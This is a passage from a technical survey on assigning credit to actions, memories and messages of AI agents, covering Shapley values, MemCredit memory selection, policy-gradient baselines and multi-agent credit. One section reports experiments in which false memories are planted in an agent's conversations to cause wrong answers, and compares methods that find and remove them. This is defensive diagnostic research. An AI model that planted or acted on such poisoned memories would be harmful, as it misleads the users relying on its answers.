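The methods so far estimate the effect of one input while the others stay as they are. But a prompt may contain a dozen notes, and a failed run several mistakes. If two inputs overlap, or if one matters only when the other is present, changing them one at a time can give neither any credit or give both full credit.

### Two notes and two errors

Suppose the prompt of a stuck job contains two notes, A and B, which both record that an earlier fix failed. The agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither note and 40% of the time with one or both. An experimenter who removes only A and reruns the job many times finds no change in the success rate, because B is still there. Removing only B also changes nothing. If the experimenter then deletes both notes as useless, the success rate falls to 20%.

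In another job, the agent edits the wrong file and then skips the tests that would have exposed the mistake. The job fails, but it would have succeeded if the agent had either edited the right file or run the tests. Undoing each error separately therefore attributes the whole failure to each one, so the shares add up to 200%.

Each of these results is correct as the effect of one input. The history includes the other note or the other error, and given that history, removing A makes no difference. The results become misleading when someone adds up the separate effects or acts on several of them at once.

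Starting with neither input reverses the pattern. Adding either note alone raises success by 20 points, so the two notes seem to be worth 40 points together. Adding either error alone to a run with no errors does no harm, so the estimated effect of each error is zero.

To find out whether two inputs interact, an experimenter can run all four combinations and calculate

interaction = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

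where v is the average outcome. The result is zero if the two effects simply add up. For success with the two notes it is 40 − 40 − 40 + 20 = −20 points, which shows that they overlap. For failure with the two errors it is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +100 points, which shows that the failure depends on the combination. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, calculate this quantity for pairs of memories in an agent's prompt and average it over different sets of other memories. Testing every pair soon becomes expensive, since a 50-step run has 1,225 pairs of steps.

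### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for contributors whose effects depend on one another. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change that it makes when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For K inputs, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

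The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected outcome when only those inputs are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order.

With two inputs there are only two orders, so the value of A is

φ_A = ½ [v(A only) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(B only)]

This is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 points for the first note and ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50 points for the first error.

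| Method | Two notes with the same fact (joint effect: 20 points) | Two errors that cause a failure together (joint effect: 100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one, keep the other | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 |
| Add one without the other | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 10 and 10 | 50 and 50 |

Shapley values always sum to the joint effect. Interchangeable inputs get equal shares, and an input that never changes the outcome gets zero. If the outcome is the sum of two scores, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values for each score. No other division has all four properties. Yang and colleagues prove that if any one of r memories is enough to do the full harm, the Shapley value of each is 1/r of that harm, while removing the memories one at a time gives each a value of zero.

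Causal Agent Replay, the software described earlier for diagnosing failed runs, estimates these values for the steps of a run. A step counts as present if the replay keeps its recorded action and as absent if the replay redraws it. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process that ends badly only if the first two steps both go wrong, as they did in the recorded run. The reported joint effect of the two steps is 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time (1 − 0.3² = 0.91).

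Redrawing one of the two steps lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.30 if the other step is kept, an effect of 0.70. If the other step is also redrawn, the chance falls from 0.30 to 0.09, an effect of only 0.21. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, with a sum of 0.909. Shah's single-step method gives too much credit here because it also redraws every later step. The two effects would be 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61.

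Exact Shapley values require the expected outcome for every set of inputs. Five notes have 32 sets, but a 50-step run has about 10¹⁵. The usual solution is to sample random orders. With K inputs, each order gives one observation for every input and requires the outcomes of K + 1 sets. For a 20-step run, 100 orders with 20 reruns per set would take 42,000 reruns.

Yang and colleagues derive a bound on the error from using L random orders when outcomes lie between 0 and 1:

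P(any value is off by ε or more) ≤ 2K exp(−Lε²/2)

The bound requires about 4,240 random orders to estimate all five values within 5 points with 95% confidence. But five notes have only 120 possible orders, and testing all 32 sets would remove the sampling error. Even 16 random orders would cover about 28 of the 32 sets on average, so sampling saves little for a short prompt, though it is worthwhile for long runs. The bound also doesn't account for noise in each set's measured success rate, which only more reruns can reduce.

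Shah's software reruns a set of inputs each time it comes up, because reusing a stored result would hide this noise and make the confidence intervals too narrow. It also follows each order of inputs to the end. Some methods save computation by stopping once the remaining inputs seem unlikely to matter, but this could miss a decisive late step.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

Li and colleagues, whose credits for the DoorKey run appeared earlier, divide the return of one recorded run among its actions. For any set Z of steps, they simulate the run again with the actions at those steps replaced by draws from a baseline policy. The contribution of the set is

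f(Z) = Y − E[Y_Z | recorded run]

where Y is the recorded return and Y_Z is the return of the simulated run. At the other steps, the agent repeats its recorded action as long as the simulated run is in the same state as the recorded one. Once the two differ, it draws a new action from its own policy. The simulation treats luck according to the independent-noise assumption discussed earlier. Putting f into Shapley's formula gives the counterfactual Shapley value of each action.

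In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a "skill" branch, where the last action decides the reward, and a "luck" branch, where a coin toss does. It again acts at random, and the baseline is its own policy. In the recorded run, the agent took the skill branch and then chose the winning action.

| Actions replaced | Expected return | Contribution f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
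| Last | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first action gets ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0.125 and the last gets ½ × 0.50 + ½ × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.375. Their sum, 0.5, is the recorded return minus the return with every action replaced. On the luck branch, the first action's credit averages zero over wins and losses, so choosing skill gets more credit, as Li and colleagues want. But in a single winning run on the luck branch, the first action gets 0.25 if the coin toss happens as soon as the agent enters the branch, because a different first action would have risked a win that the recorded toss had already secured. So when credit depends on how a run turned out, an action can still get credit for luck in that run.

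Li and colleagues set four requirements for causal credit:

1. Causal admissibility: an action that cannot change the outcome gets zero.
2. Causal power: an action that can change the outcome gets some credit, positive or negative.
3. Causal normality: if two actions have the same effects, the one whose worse alternatives are more likely under the baseline policy gets more credit.
4. Causal effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

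The proof offered that counterfactual Shapley values meet all four requirements does not account for positive and negative contributions cancelling in its argument for causal power. Suppose an agent always writes and reads its data in CSV format, while the baseline policy always uses JSON, and the recorded run succeeded. Replacing either action alone makes the run fail, so each contributes 1. Replacing both lets it succeed again, so together they contribute 0. The credit for writing is ½ × 1 + ½ × (0 − 1) = 0, and the credit for reading is also 0, even though changing either action alone would have made the run fail.

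Estimating the credit of each step separately would require a new batch of simulations for every step. Li and colleagues avoid this by rearranging Shapley's formula so that each set appears only once:

φₜ = Σ κₜ(Z) f(Z)

κₜ(Z) = 1 / [T × C(T − 1, |Z| − 1)] if the simulation replaces step t

κₜ(Z) = −1 / [T × C(T − 1, |Z|)] if it does not

T is the number of steps, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each simulated run contributes to every step's credit, with a positive weight for the steps replaced in that run and a negative weight for the rest. In the example, replacing only the first action gives f = 0.25, which adds 0.125 to the first action's credit and subtracts 0.125 from the last action's. Dividing each term by the probability of sampling that set of replaced steps makes the average correct.

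The noise depends heavily on which sets are sampled. The weights are largest for sets that contain almost none or almost all of the steps, but flipping a coin for each step would almost never produce such sets when a run has many steps. Li and colleagues therefore sample them more often. In a 100-step run, their rule is about five times as likely to replace one step as to replace 50. They also pair each set with its opposite, which replaces exactly the steps that the first set keeps.

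Long runs remain difficult when every step has to be right. If a replaced action is correct half the time, replacing 12 actions leaves the path to the goal intact in only one of 4,096 simulations on average. Li and colleagues report that, for this reason, their estimates become noisier on longer versions of the combinatorial lock. For the 13-step DoorKey run, they simulated 4,096 sets, half the number of possible sets.

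### Average contribution or contribution in context

The Shapley value can be the same for inputs that call for opposite decisions. For example, notes A and B might contain the same fact, while notes C and D contain the two halves of an instruction and are useless apart. If each pair raises success from 20% to 40%, each note has a Shapley value of 10 points. But removing A has no effect on success while B is present, whereas removing C lowers it by 20 points. If each note took up prompt space worth 3 points, it would be best to keep both C and D but only one of A and B.

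The Shapley value also averages over combinations that may never occur. If the memory system puts B in every prompt, A's effect without B is irrelevant to whether to add A, but it still gets half the weight in A's Shapley value.

The alternative is to measure a contribution given what else is present. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, define the credit of memory i as

Δᵢ(S) = V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)

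where S is the set of other memories in the prompt and V is the expected return from the current state under a fixed policy and horizon. This is the effect defined at the start, with the other memories counted as part of the history. Note A has a credit of 20 points if the prompt is empty and 0 if it contains B.

Conditional credit measures whether adding one memory to this prompt helps, but it can miss good combinations. A system that starts with an empty prompt and adds one memory at a time will never add C or D, because neither helps alone. The Shapley value is more useful for finding such candidates, since it would show that C and D are worth testing together, and for dividing responsibility in a report on a failure. Any decision based on it still requires a test of the actual change.

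### MemCredit: choosing memories under a token budget

Guo and colleagues' system, MemCredit, uses conditional credit to choose which parts of an agent's history to include in its next prompt. It splits the history into short memories, such as a user's requirement or a failed action. It measures the credit of some memories by replay, trains a predictor on the results, and uses the predictions to select memories that fit within a token limit. It does not change the agent's own model.

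A memory's credit depends on which other memories are in the prompt, so the procedure has to measure it in a variety of reference contexts. For each memory tested, it picks one of five prompt sizes, ranging from the size of that memory to the full token budget. With a 500-token budget and a 40-token memory, the sizes are 40, 155, 270, 385 and 500 tokens. The procedure then goes through the other memories in random order and adds each one that fits. The two branches of the comparison are the finished prompt and the same prompt without the tested memory.

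Both branches start from the same reconstructed environment state and keep the other memories in the same order. The difference between the branches includes any effect of lengthening the prompt or moving other text, as it should, because adding the memory in practice would have those effects too.

Guo and colleagues ran 1,041 such interventions on 45 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 86.9% of them, the memory had no measurable effect. The mean credit was 0.054 overall, 0.176 after failures and 0.029 otherwise. A memory's relevance to the current situation, as judged by similarity of meaning, was almost uncorrelated with its credit (rank correlation −0.011, 95% interval −0.073 to 0.077). The correlation was −0.191 in a subset that covered 11 tasks in depth and +0.135 in a broader subset of 44, so its sign depended on the choice of tasks.

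The definition allows any horizon, but the experiment scored only the next action, so these credits do not measure long-run return. An action scored +1 if it won the task, −1 if it was not allowed or repeated a failed action, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a memory leads the agent to walk to the kitchen, where the missing cup is, instead of the bedroom. Both moves score 0, so the memory gets no credit even if it determines whether the agent later wins. The scoring also helps explain why credit was higher after failures, since an agent can be penalized for repeating a failed action only after one has failed.

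Duplicates may also account for some of the zeros. The reported averages come from removing one memory from the full set of candidates, so a memory whose content also appears elsewhere gets no credit. Guo and colleagues also ran each pair of branches only once. The share of memories with no effect on the final result could therefore be much lower than 86.9%.

The predictor estimates a memory's credit from information available before the agent acts. This information covers the memory itself, such as its age, type and relevance, and the prompt so far, including how much of the memory's text it already contains and how many tokens remain. On tasks outside its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.220 with the measured credits. A predictor that used only relevance and age scored −0.031, and one trained on shuffled credits scored 0.048. The full predictor did better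 at separating helpful memories from the rest, ranking a random helpful memory above a random other one 74% of the time.

To build a prompt, MemCredit collects a broad pool of relevant memories. Starting with an empty selection, it adds the memory with the highest predicted credit per token, recalculates the predictions for the remaining memories, and repeats until no useful memory fits. Suppose A and B contain the same fact and each has a predicted credit of 0.20, but A takes 40 tokens and B takes 50. MemCredit adds A first. B's predicted credit should then drop to about zero, so the next choice might be an unrelated memory with a predicted credit of 0.06.

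On 134 new ALFWorld tasks with a budget of 500 tokens, the agent succeeded on 86.57% with MemCredit and 82.84% with MemArbiter, the best competing method. With BM25, a standard retrieval method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, it succeeded on 65.67%. Success rates varied by up to 3 points between repeated runs of the same setup, so MemCredit's lead over BM25 is clear, but its lead over MemArbiter, which amounts to five tasks, is less certain. With 750 tokens, MemCredit reached 90.30% and BM25 reached 81.34%. The gap is smaller because selecting memories well matters less when more of them fit.

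MemCredit led BM25 by 16 to 20 points whether BM25's runs on a task contained few or many failed actions. In WebShop, a simulated online store, MemCredit scored 0.612 with 152 memory tokens per decision, compared with 0.407 for BM25 with 597.

The gains seem large for such a weak predictor, perhaps because most memories in the pool add nothing, so avoiding clutter and repetition helps even if the exact ranking is poor. The experiments did not include dropping memories at random to reach the same prompt length, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from shorter prompts. They are better evidence that the selection method works as a whole than that the individual credits are accurate.

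Guo and colleagues also swapped in other models to choose the actions, testing four models, each with limits of 15 and 50 steps. MemCredit beat BM25 in seven of the eight settings. BM25 was slightly ahead with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 50 steps. Since a memory's credit depends on the policy that uses it, credits measured with one model may not suit another.

### Other ways to value memories by intervention

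Several other methods also change a memory and measure the result, but they use different comparisons. CMI (Srivastava, 2026, *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) compares using each memory alone with using no memory. MeClear uses Shapley values to find harmful memories, then tries removing the worst one, the worst two, and so on until the agent answers correctly.

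The two other methods are part of training. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents D2Skill, which stores short pieces of advice called skills. D2Skill runs half of the attempts at each task with the retrieved skills and half without. It then gives every general skill retrieved for the task the same credit, which is the difference in success rate between the two halves. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite a running summary at every step. It credits each rewrite by putting the previous summary back and measuring how much the model's probability of the correct answer falls.

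The four notes from the previous example show how much the choice of comparison matters. If each method measured its own comparison perfectly, it would divide the credit as follows.

| Method | Compared with | A and B, which contain the same fact | C and D, useful only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava | No memory | Full credit for each | None for either |
| Guo and colleagues | The memories selected so far | Full credit for the first, none for the second | None for either at the start |
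| Yang and colleagues | An average over all sets | Half each | Half each |
| Tu and colleagues | No skills | Full credit for each | Full credit for each |
| Yan and colleagues | The previous summary | Full credit for the earlier addition | Full credit for the later addition |

Yang and colleagues tested the first kind of dependence by planting false memories in long conversations. In 285 of their 745 cases, they planted two false memories that could each cause a wrong answer alone. Removing one memory at a time restored the correct answer in only 6.3% of these cases, while MeClear restored it in 68.4%. In 85 other cases, the two false memories caused a wrong answer only together, and MeClear restored the correct answer in 91.8%. The overall results imply that removing one memory at a time also worked in about 92% of those 85 cases, which makes sense because removing either memory is enough.

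Methods other than Shapley values can also find duplicates. ContextCite, which removes random groups of memories and fits a linear model to the results, restored the correct answer in 81.5% of all cases, close to MeClear's 82.3%. Unlike one-at-a-time removal, both methods remove several memories at once.

An empty prompt is a poor reference for detecting harm. In Srivastava's 87 test questions, harmful memories lowered the score by only 0.033 on average when tested alone. The agent usually answered badly without any memory, so a false one could not make the score much worse. A false memory might do far more damage alongside a true memory that it contradicts. CMI selected none of the harmful memories, but it also used the benchmark's labels to filter them out, so we can learn little about the intervention test from this result. CMI's average task score was 0.846, nearly the same as the 0.845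 for a method that stored memories as short lessons, but CMI used fewer than one memory per question, compared with three for the other method.

CMI and MeClear also score trial answers for correctness before choosing a prompt. This is possible when diagnosing a known failure, but an agent facing a new question has no correct answer to check against. MemCredit's predictor avoids this problem because it needs outcomes only during training.

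D2Skill's shared credit adds little computation because the comparison uses attempts that training needs anyway. But a useless skill gets the same credit as a useful one retrieved with it, and their credit can differ over time only if the system also retrieves them separately. A skill for a particular step is credited with the result of its run minus the average result without skills, so it also shares credit with everything else in that run.

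HiMPO's comparison also has a problem with duplicates. When the agent rewrites its summary, the latest tool result is still in the prompt, so copying that result into the summary adds little to the likelihood of the correct answer. Yan and colleagues consider this an advantage when the tool was wrong, because the summary isn't blamed for the tool's error. But a faithful copy of a correct result would also get little credit, even though the summary may contain the only copy a few steps later. Their method can pass credit back from later rewrites to earlier ones, which may recover part of the lost credit.

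Yan and colleagues tested their credits on 250 recorded runs on search questions by restoring the previous summary at one step and letting the agent continue. The answer score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.030 lower when they undid the rewrite with the highest credit than when they kept it. The drop was 0.011 for a random rewrite and 0.003 for the one with the lowest credit. The rank correlation between credit and measured effect was 0.16, so the credits were better than chance at picking out important rewrites but unreliable for judging any single one.

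## Training policies with estimated effects

A training algorithm can use estimated effects to determine which of an agent's choices to make more likely. It combines thousands of estimates, so random errors matter less than they do when diagnosing one run, but errors that are consistently in the same direction still distort the policy. Many of the methods below are therefore designed to reduce the noise in each estimate without changing its average.

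### From an effect to an update

A policy-gradient method runs the agent and then changes the policy's settings by

update = Σₜ creditₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is the history before it, and ∇ log π is the change in the settings that makes this action more likely. A positive credit makes the action more likely next time and a negative credit makes it less likely. REINFORCE uses the return as the credit.

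Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain that one can leave out the rewards that came before the action and subtract a baseline b from the rest. The baseline is usually the return that the agent could expect before it acted. Subtracting it does not change the average update, because the probabilities of the available actions always sum to 1:

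Σₐ π(a | h) × b × ∇ log π(a | h) = b × Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = b × ∇1 = 0

Moving b outside the sum is possible only if b is the same whichever action the agent takes.

In the running example, the memory system shows the note on 80% of stuck jobs. Suppose a single setting controls this probability through the standard logistic curve. Then ∇ log π is 0.2 when the system shows the note and −0.8 when it does not. The table gives the average and the variance of the update from one stuck job.

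| Baseline | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 0.36, the expected return of a stuck job | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| 0.24, the best constant | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Expected return given the job's luck | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 0.40 with the note, 0.20 without it | 0 | 0.028 |

The best constant is E[g²G] / E[g²], where g is ∇ log π. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) gives a version for teams of agents. Here, the best constant is lower than the expected return because rare actions cause the largest updates, and stuck jobs without the note usually fail.

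The fourth row assumes the monotone noise described earlier, under which 20% of stuck jobs succeed either way, 20% succeed only with the note and 60% fail either way. The expected returns for these three kinds of job are 1, 0.8 and 0 respectively. Using the expected return for the job's kind as the baseline, instead of 0.36, halves the variance, so the same precision takes half as many jobs. This baseline is valid even though the job's kind is only learned afterwards, because the note doesn't affect which kind a job is.

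The baseline in the last row breaks the rule because it depends on whether the system showed the note. Subtracting it removes the note's effect along with everything else, so the system learns nothing.

### Difference rewards and COMA

Research on teams of agents faced this problem early, because a team's reward depends on many choices at once. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, trace one solution to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's difference rewards (2001). Agent i's credit is the team's return minus the return with that agent's action replaced by a fixed default:

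Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with aᵢ replaced by the default)

The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so it is a valid baseline for that agent. Computing it exactly requires a simulator or a known formula for the team's return.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the default with an average over the agent's own policy and replaces the second run with a learned critic Q:

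Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σₓ πᵢ(x | hᵢ) Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by x)

The sum runs over every action x that agent i could have taken while the others acted as they did. If the memory system were one agent in such a team and the critic were accurate, showing the note on a stuck job would get 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, the usual advantage. The sum is easy to compute for a game with a few moves, but a language model's action may be a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. COMA also needs a critic that can predict small differences between actions, which the critics in the wildfire study could not do.

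### Hindsight credit assignment

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from an outcome and asks how much more likely the action looks now that the outcome is known. The action value is

Q(h, a) = E[ G × P(a | h, outcome) / π(a | h) ]

where the average is over runs of the current policy from history h, and the outcome is either the return or a later state. After a stuck job succeeds, the probability that the system had shown the note is 0.32 / 0.36 = 89%, compared with 80% beforehand. The ratio is 1.11, and multiplying it by the 36% average success rate gives 40%, the success rate with the note. The same successes also give a value for leaving the note out: the ratio is 11% / 20% = 0.56, which gives 20%. One run can therefore update the estimates for actions that the agent did not take.

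This applies Bayes' rule to what usually happens, so the result is an interventional value and doesn't describe the particular run. Its accuracy also depends on what the history records. In a log that does not record whether jobs were stuck, 42% of successful jobs had the note, compared with 50% of all jobs. The formula then gives a 50% success rate with the note, the same confounded rate as before.

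Hindsight adds no information if the outcome is a later state and the note is still in the transcript, because the action can then be read from the state with certainty. The ratio is 1.25 for showing the note and 0 for leaving it out, so only runs with the note contribute to the note's value.

### Alice, Megan and the independence condition

Mesnard and colleagues use hindsight to improve the baseline instead. In their example, Alice joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a standard policy gradient makes everything Alice did more likely. The usual baseline does not help. Alice would have assumed an average teammate and an even chance of winning, so her baseline is 0 and her credit is +1.

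After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. If teams with Megan win 95% of their games, the expected result is 0.9 and Alice's credit falls to 0.1. The baseline can account for Megan's skill because Alice's play did not cause it. But it should not include Megan's goal, because a pass from Alice might have set it up, and including the goal could hide the value of that pass.

Mesnard and colleagues call their method counterfactual credit assignment, or CCA. The credit is

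creditₜ = Gₜ − V(hₜ, Φₜ)

where Φₜ is a summary of the whole run, including what happened after the action, and V is the return to expect given the history and the summary. The update is unbiased if Φₜ is independent of the action given the history. They prove that the average squared credit is then no larger than with the ordinary baseline.

A neural network learns the summary, which should help predict the return but contain no information about the action. To enforce the second requirement, another network predicts the action from the history and the summary, and training penalizes the summary if the predictions differ from the policy's probabilities.

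"Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" first tests CCA on a task with a single choice. The agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number, but random noise changes its reward. It also receives feedback that mixes the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise grew, an ordinary policy gradient became much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. With almost no noise, CCA did worse than the policy gradient because its summary still contained some information about the action, so part of the agent's own success was treated as luck. Weakening the penalty that keeps the summary independent of the action made performance much worse.

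The second test used a version of Key-to-Door in which opening the door gives a reward of 1 and each of ten apples gives either 1 or 10, with the value fixed for the episode. The apples can change the return by 90 points, while the key is worth 1. CCA quickly learned to fetch the key. An ordinary actor-critic, which uses a baseline without hindsight, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. When every apple gave a reward of 1, the actor-critic solved the task perfectly and CCA matched it. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment performed poorly even then, perhaps because errors in their learned probabilities feed directly into the update.

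In a third test, each episode interleaved up to six small tasks, and the reward for a choice arrived only after the agent had worked on other tasks. CCA learned all of the tasks within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic had learned only the ones with large rewards.

### COCOA and what counts as a counterfactual

COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), from Alexander Meulemans and colleagues in 2023, measures how much an action contributes to reaching a reward. In the notation that Li and colleagues use to compare credit methods, the contribution is

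w(h, a, u) = P(u | h, a) / P(u | h) − 1

where u describes a later event, typically the reward itself. On a stuck job, the note's contribution to success is 0.40 / 0.36 − 1 = +0.11, and the contribution of leaving it out is −0.44. Multiplying these by the average return of 0.36 gives the two advantages, 0.04 and −0.16. By Bayes' rule, the contribution equals the ratio from hindsight credit assignment minus 1. Using the reward as the event avoids the problem with transcripts, because a reward of 1 does not reveal whether there was a note.

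Several of these methods have "counterfactual" in their names, but Li and colleagues point out that previous work on hindsight used the word to mean conditioning on later events. In the table, the word has the stricter sense defined earlier.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | A counterfactual if both runs share their luck, otherwise a noisy interventional effect | A simulator or a formula for the return |
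| COMA | An interventional effect | An accurate critic and a short list of actions |
| Hindsight credit assignment | An interventional effect | Accurate probabilities of past actions given outcomes |
| CCA | A counterfactual given the summary Φ, but not given the whole run | A summary independent of the action |
| COCOA | An interventional effect | Accurate probabilities of rewards or actions |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | A counterfactual for one run, assuming independent noise | A simulator that can return to recorded states |

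The proof behind CCA's entry also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal graph makes them so. Without this assumption, the summary could happen to be independent of the action even though the action affects it. The baseline would still be valid but would no longer describe what would have happened to the same job with a different action.

A policy can be trained without estimating a counterfactual. The methods are designed to produce the same average update when their probabilities, critics or summaries are accurate, so the reason to prefer one is that it needs less data or computation to reach a good policy.

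### Skill, luck and the combinatorial lock

Li and colleagues used their counterfactual Shapley values to build a training method called φ-PPO. After each run, it simulates M altered versions of that run, estimates each action's credit, and trains PPO on these credits instead of the environment's rewards. It also uses prioritized trajectory replay, which stores old runs and trains more often on the parts with large credits.

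Training a policy with estimated effects is expected to help in three ways. First, actions that cannot affect the return get no credit, so they add no noise. Second, luck that affects a run and its altered versions equally cancels out when their returns are compared. Third, credit for a final reward reaches the first action after one episode, whereas the simplest methods for learning values pass it back one step per episode. The benefit is expected to be small when most actions matter, when nothing is random, or when rewards follow immediately.

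The comparison covered PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit methods, including RUDDER, CCA, COCOA and two versions of hindsight credit assignment. Training counted as successful if the agent gave the best action a probability above 90% at every step that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

On the 100-step Skill and Luck task, each method had 50 attempts per noise level and up to 3,000 episodes per attempt. At a noise level of 3, φ-PPO was the most reliable method, while PPO and REINFORCE failed. Without reward noise, several older methods matched or beat φ-PPO, whose credits were still noisy because it simulated only one altered version per run. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end with the same observation, which gives no information about the first choice. φ-PPO uses twice as many simulated steps per episode, but Li and colleagues report that it needed at most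 a quarter as many episodes.

In a separate task called Fork, the number of decisive actions varied. With 100 steps, noise of 10 and a single decisive action at the start, φ-PPO succeeded in every attempt, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. φ-PPO needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO and half as many simulated steps.

The combinatorial lock, described earlier, tests how well a method handles delay. Every action on the way to the full reward matters, and there is no noise. Random exploration would almost never find the full reward on a long lock, so each method started with one perfect run in its memory. In 20 attempts at each length from 5 to 25 steps, φ-PPO was the only method that kept working beyond 10 steps, and the performance of all the others had collapsed by 15.

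That result depended on both the replay method and the new credits. Without prioritized replay, failed runs soon crowded out the one perfect run. PPO with prioritized replay but without the new credits also failed. φ-PPO became less reliable on the longest locks, where its credit estimates are noisiest.

φ-PPO leads on the lock only when training is measured in episodes. It simulated 16 altered versions of each run, so each episode took 17 times as many steps as with the other methods, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not come out ahead when total simulation is counted. It also needs a simulator that can return to recorded states, while the other methods need only ordinary runs. Saving episodes may still be worth the extra simulation when real experience is hard to collect and simulation is easy to run, as in robotics. The training experiments all used small artificial tasks,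 and tests on Atari games and simulated robots remain future work.

### Corrections and masked text

Research on language models uses effects in more varied ways. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use them to choose training examples. They show a model its own failed solution to a math problem and a correct reference solution. The model finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone.

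The replacement steps were tested on 334 problems that the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed 128 times in a row. Continuing from the original wrong step gave a correct answer 0.07% of the time, and so did letting the model resample that step. Continuing from the replacement gave a correct answer 1.56% of the time, and the number of problems solved at least once rose from 29 to 80. When the model wrote replacements without seeing the reference solution, the success rate was 0.17%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the reference solution, which the model will not have for a new problem.

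Yang, Bai and colleagues kept only replacements that led to at least one correct answer in 32 continuations. They trained the model to imitate its original solution up to the error, followed by the replacement. They left out the rest of the successful solution because imitating it made the model solve fewer problems. They then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using GRPO. The measured effect therefore determines which examples the model imitates, but it isn't used as credit in the policy-gradient update.

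On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, the final model scored 25.6%, compared with 23.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 11.7% for the original model. The reported overall averages, 33.7 for the final model and 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, include the training problems. Over the four test sets alone, the final model's lead is about 3 points instead of 5.5.

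Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, change the weight of each part of a solution. They replace one calculation or sentence s with blank padding and measure how much the model's probability of its final answer falls:

importance(s) = log P(answer | full reasoning) − log P(answer | reasoning without s)

The method rescales these scores to weights between 0.5 and 4, then multiplies them by the credit the run would normally get from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Because the weight depends on what the model wrote, it can change the average update, unlike a baseline. The measurement is closer to a direct effect than a total one, since the later text stays the same. For example, if a solution calculates a number and repeats it two lines later, blanking the calculation may have little effect. By Zhang's standards, the scores are a proxy, because the study did not check them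 against restored runs.

The scores contain some useful information. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important passages as among the least important. Reversing the weights gave lower accuracy than equal weights for all three models tested. The gain from the correct weights was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points after 500 steps, over three training runs per model. It was statistically significant for only one of the three models.

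### Credit within a team of language models

Chen, Sun and colleagues measure effects by rerunning. In their teams, each agent reads only text that the system has recorded, so restoring the text restores everything that can affect the rest of the run. Their method, C3, samples several alternative messages at one point, lets the team finish from each, and compares the results:

creditⱼ = average return after message j − average return after the other messages

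If the messages are drawn from the agent's own policy, this is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. The other messages are independent of message j, so their average return is a valid baseline.

In training, one agent writes a plan and another solves the problem. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each plan, giving eight graded answers. The comparison methods also get eight, from eight separate runs. Because four solutions share each plan, C3 needs only 10 messages instead of 16, but it tries two plans per problem instead of eight.

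Chen and colleagues also checked the credits directly. They ranked alternative plans by the results of 16 new continuations each. C3's ranking from four continuations correlated at 0.69 with this reference, while two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, although it needs no continuations once trained.

Longer chains were harder to score. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and ranked the first agent's messages using each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten, mainly because the first message in the longer chain hardly affected the result, so there was little difference between messages to rank. Longer chains also divide a fixed budget among more decision points. Eight continuations per problem, divided among five decision points, give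 fewer than two alternatives per point, and a comparison needs at least two.

Li, Tian and colleagues use a cheaper comparison in CCPO. A "Thinker" writes some reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is

Δ = team's score − Solver's score without the Thinker's message

The Solver's answer without the message does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so the second term is a valid baseline. The credit measures whether having a Thinker helped, not whether this message was better than another the Thinker might have written. Chen and colleagues show that using this baseline shifts the credit of every message at the same point equally, so their ranking stays the same.

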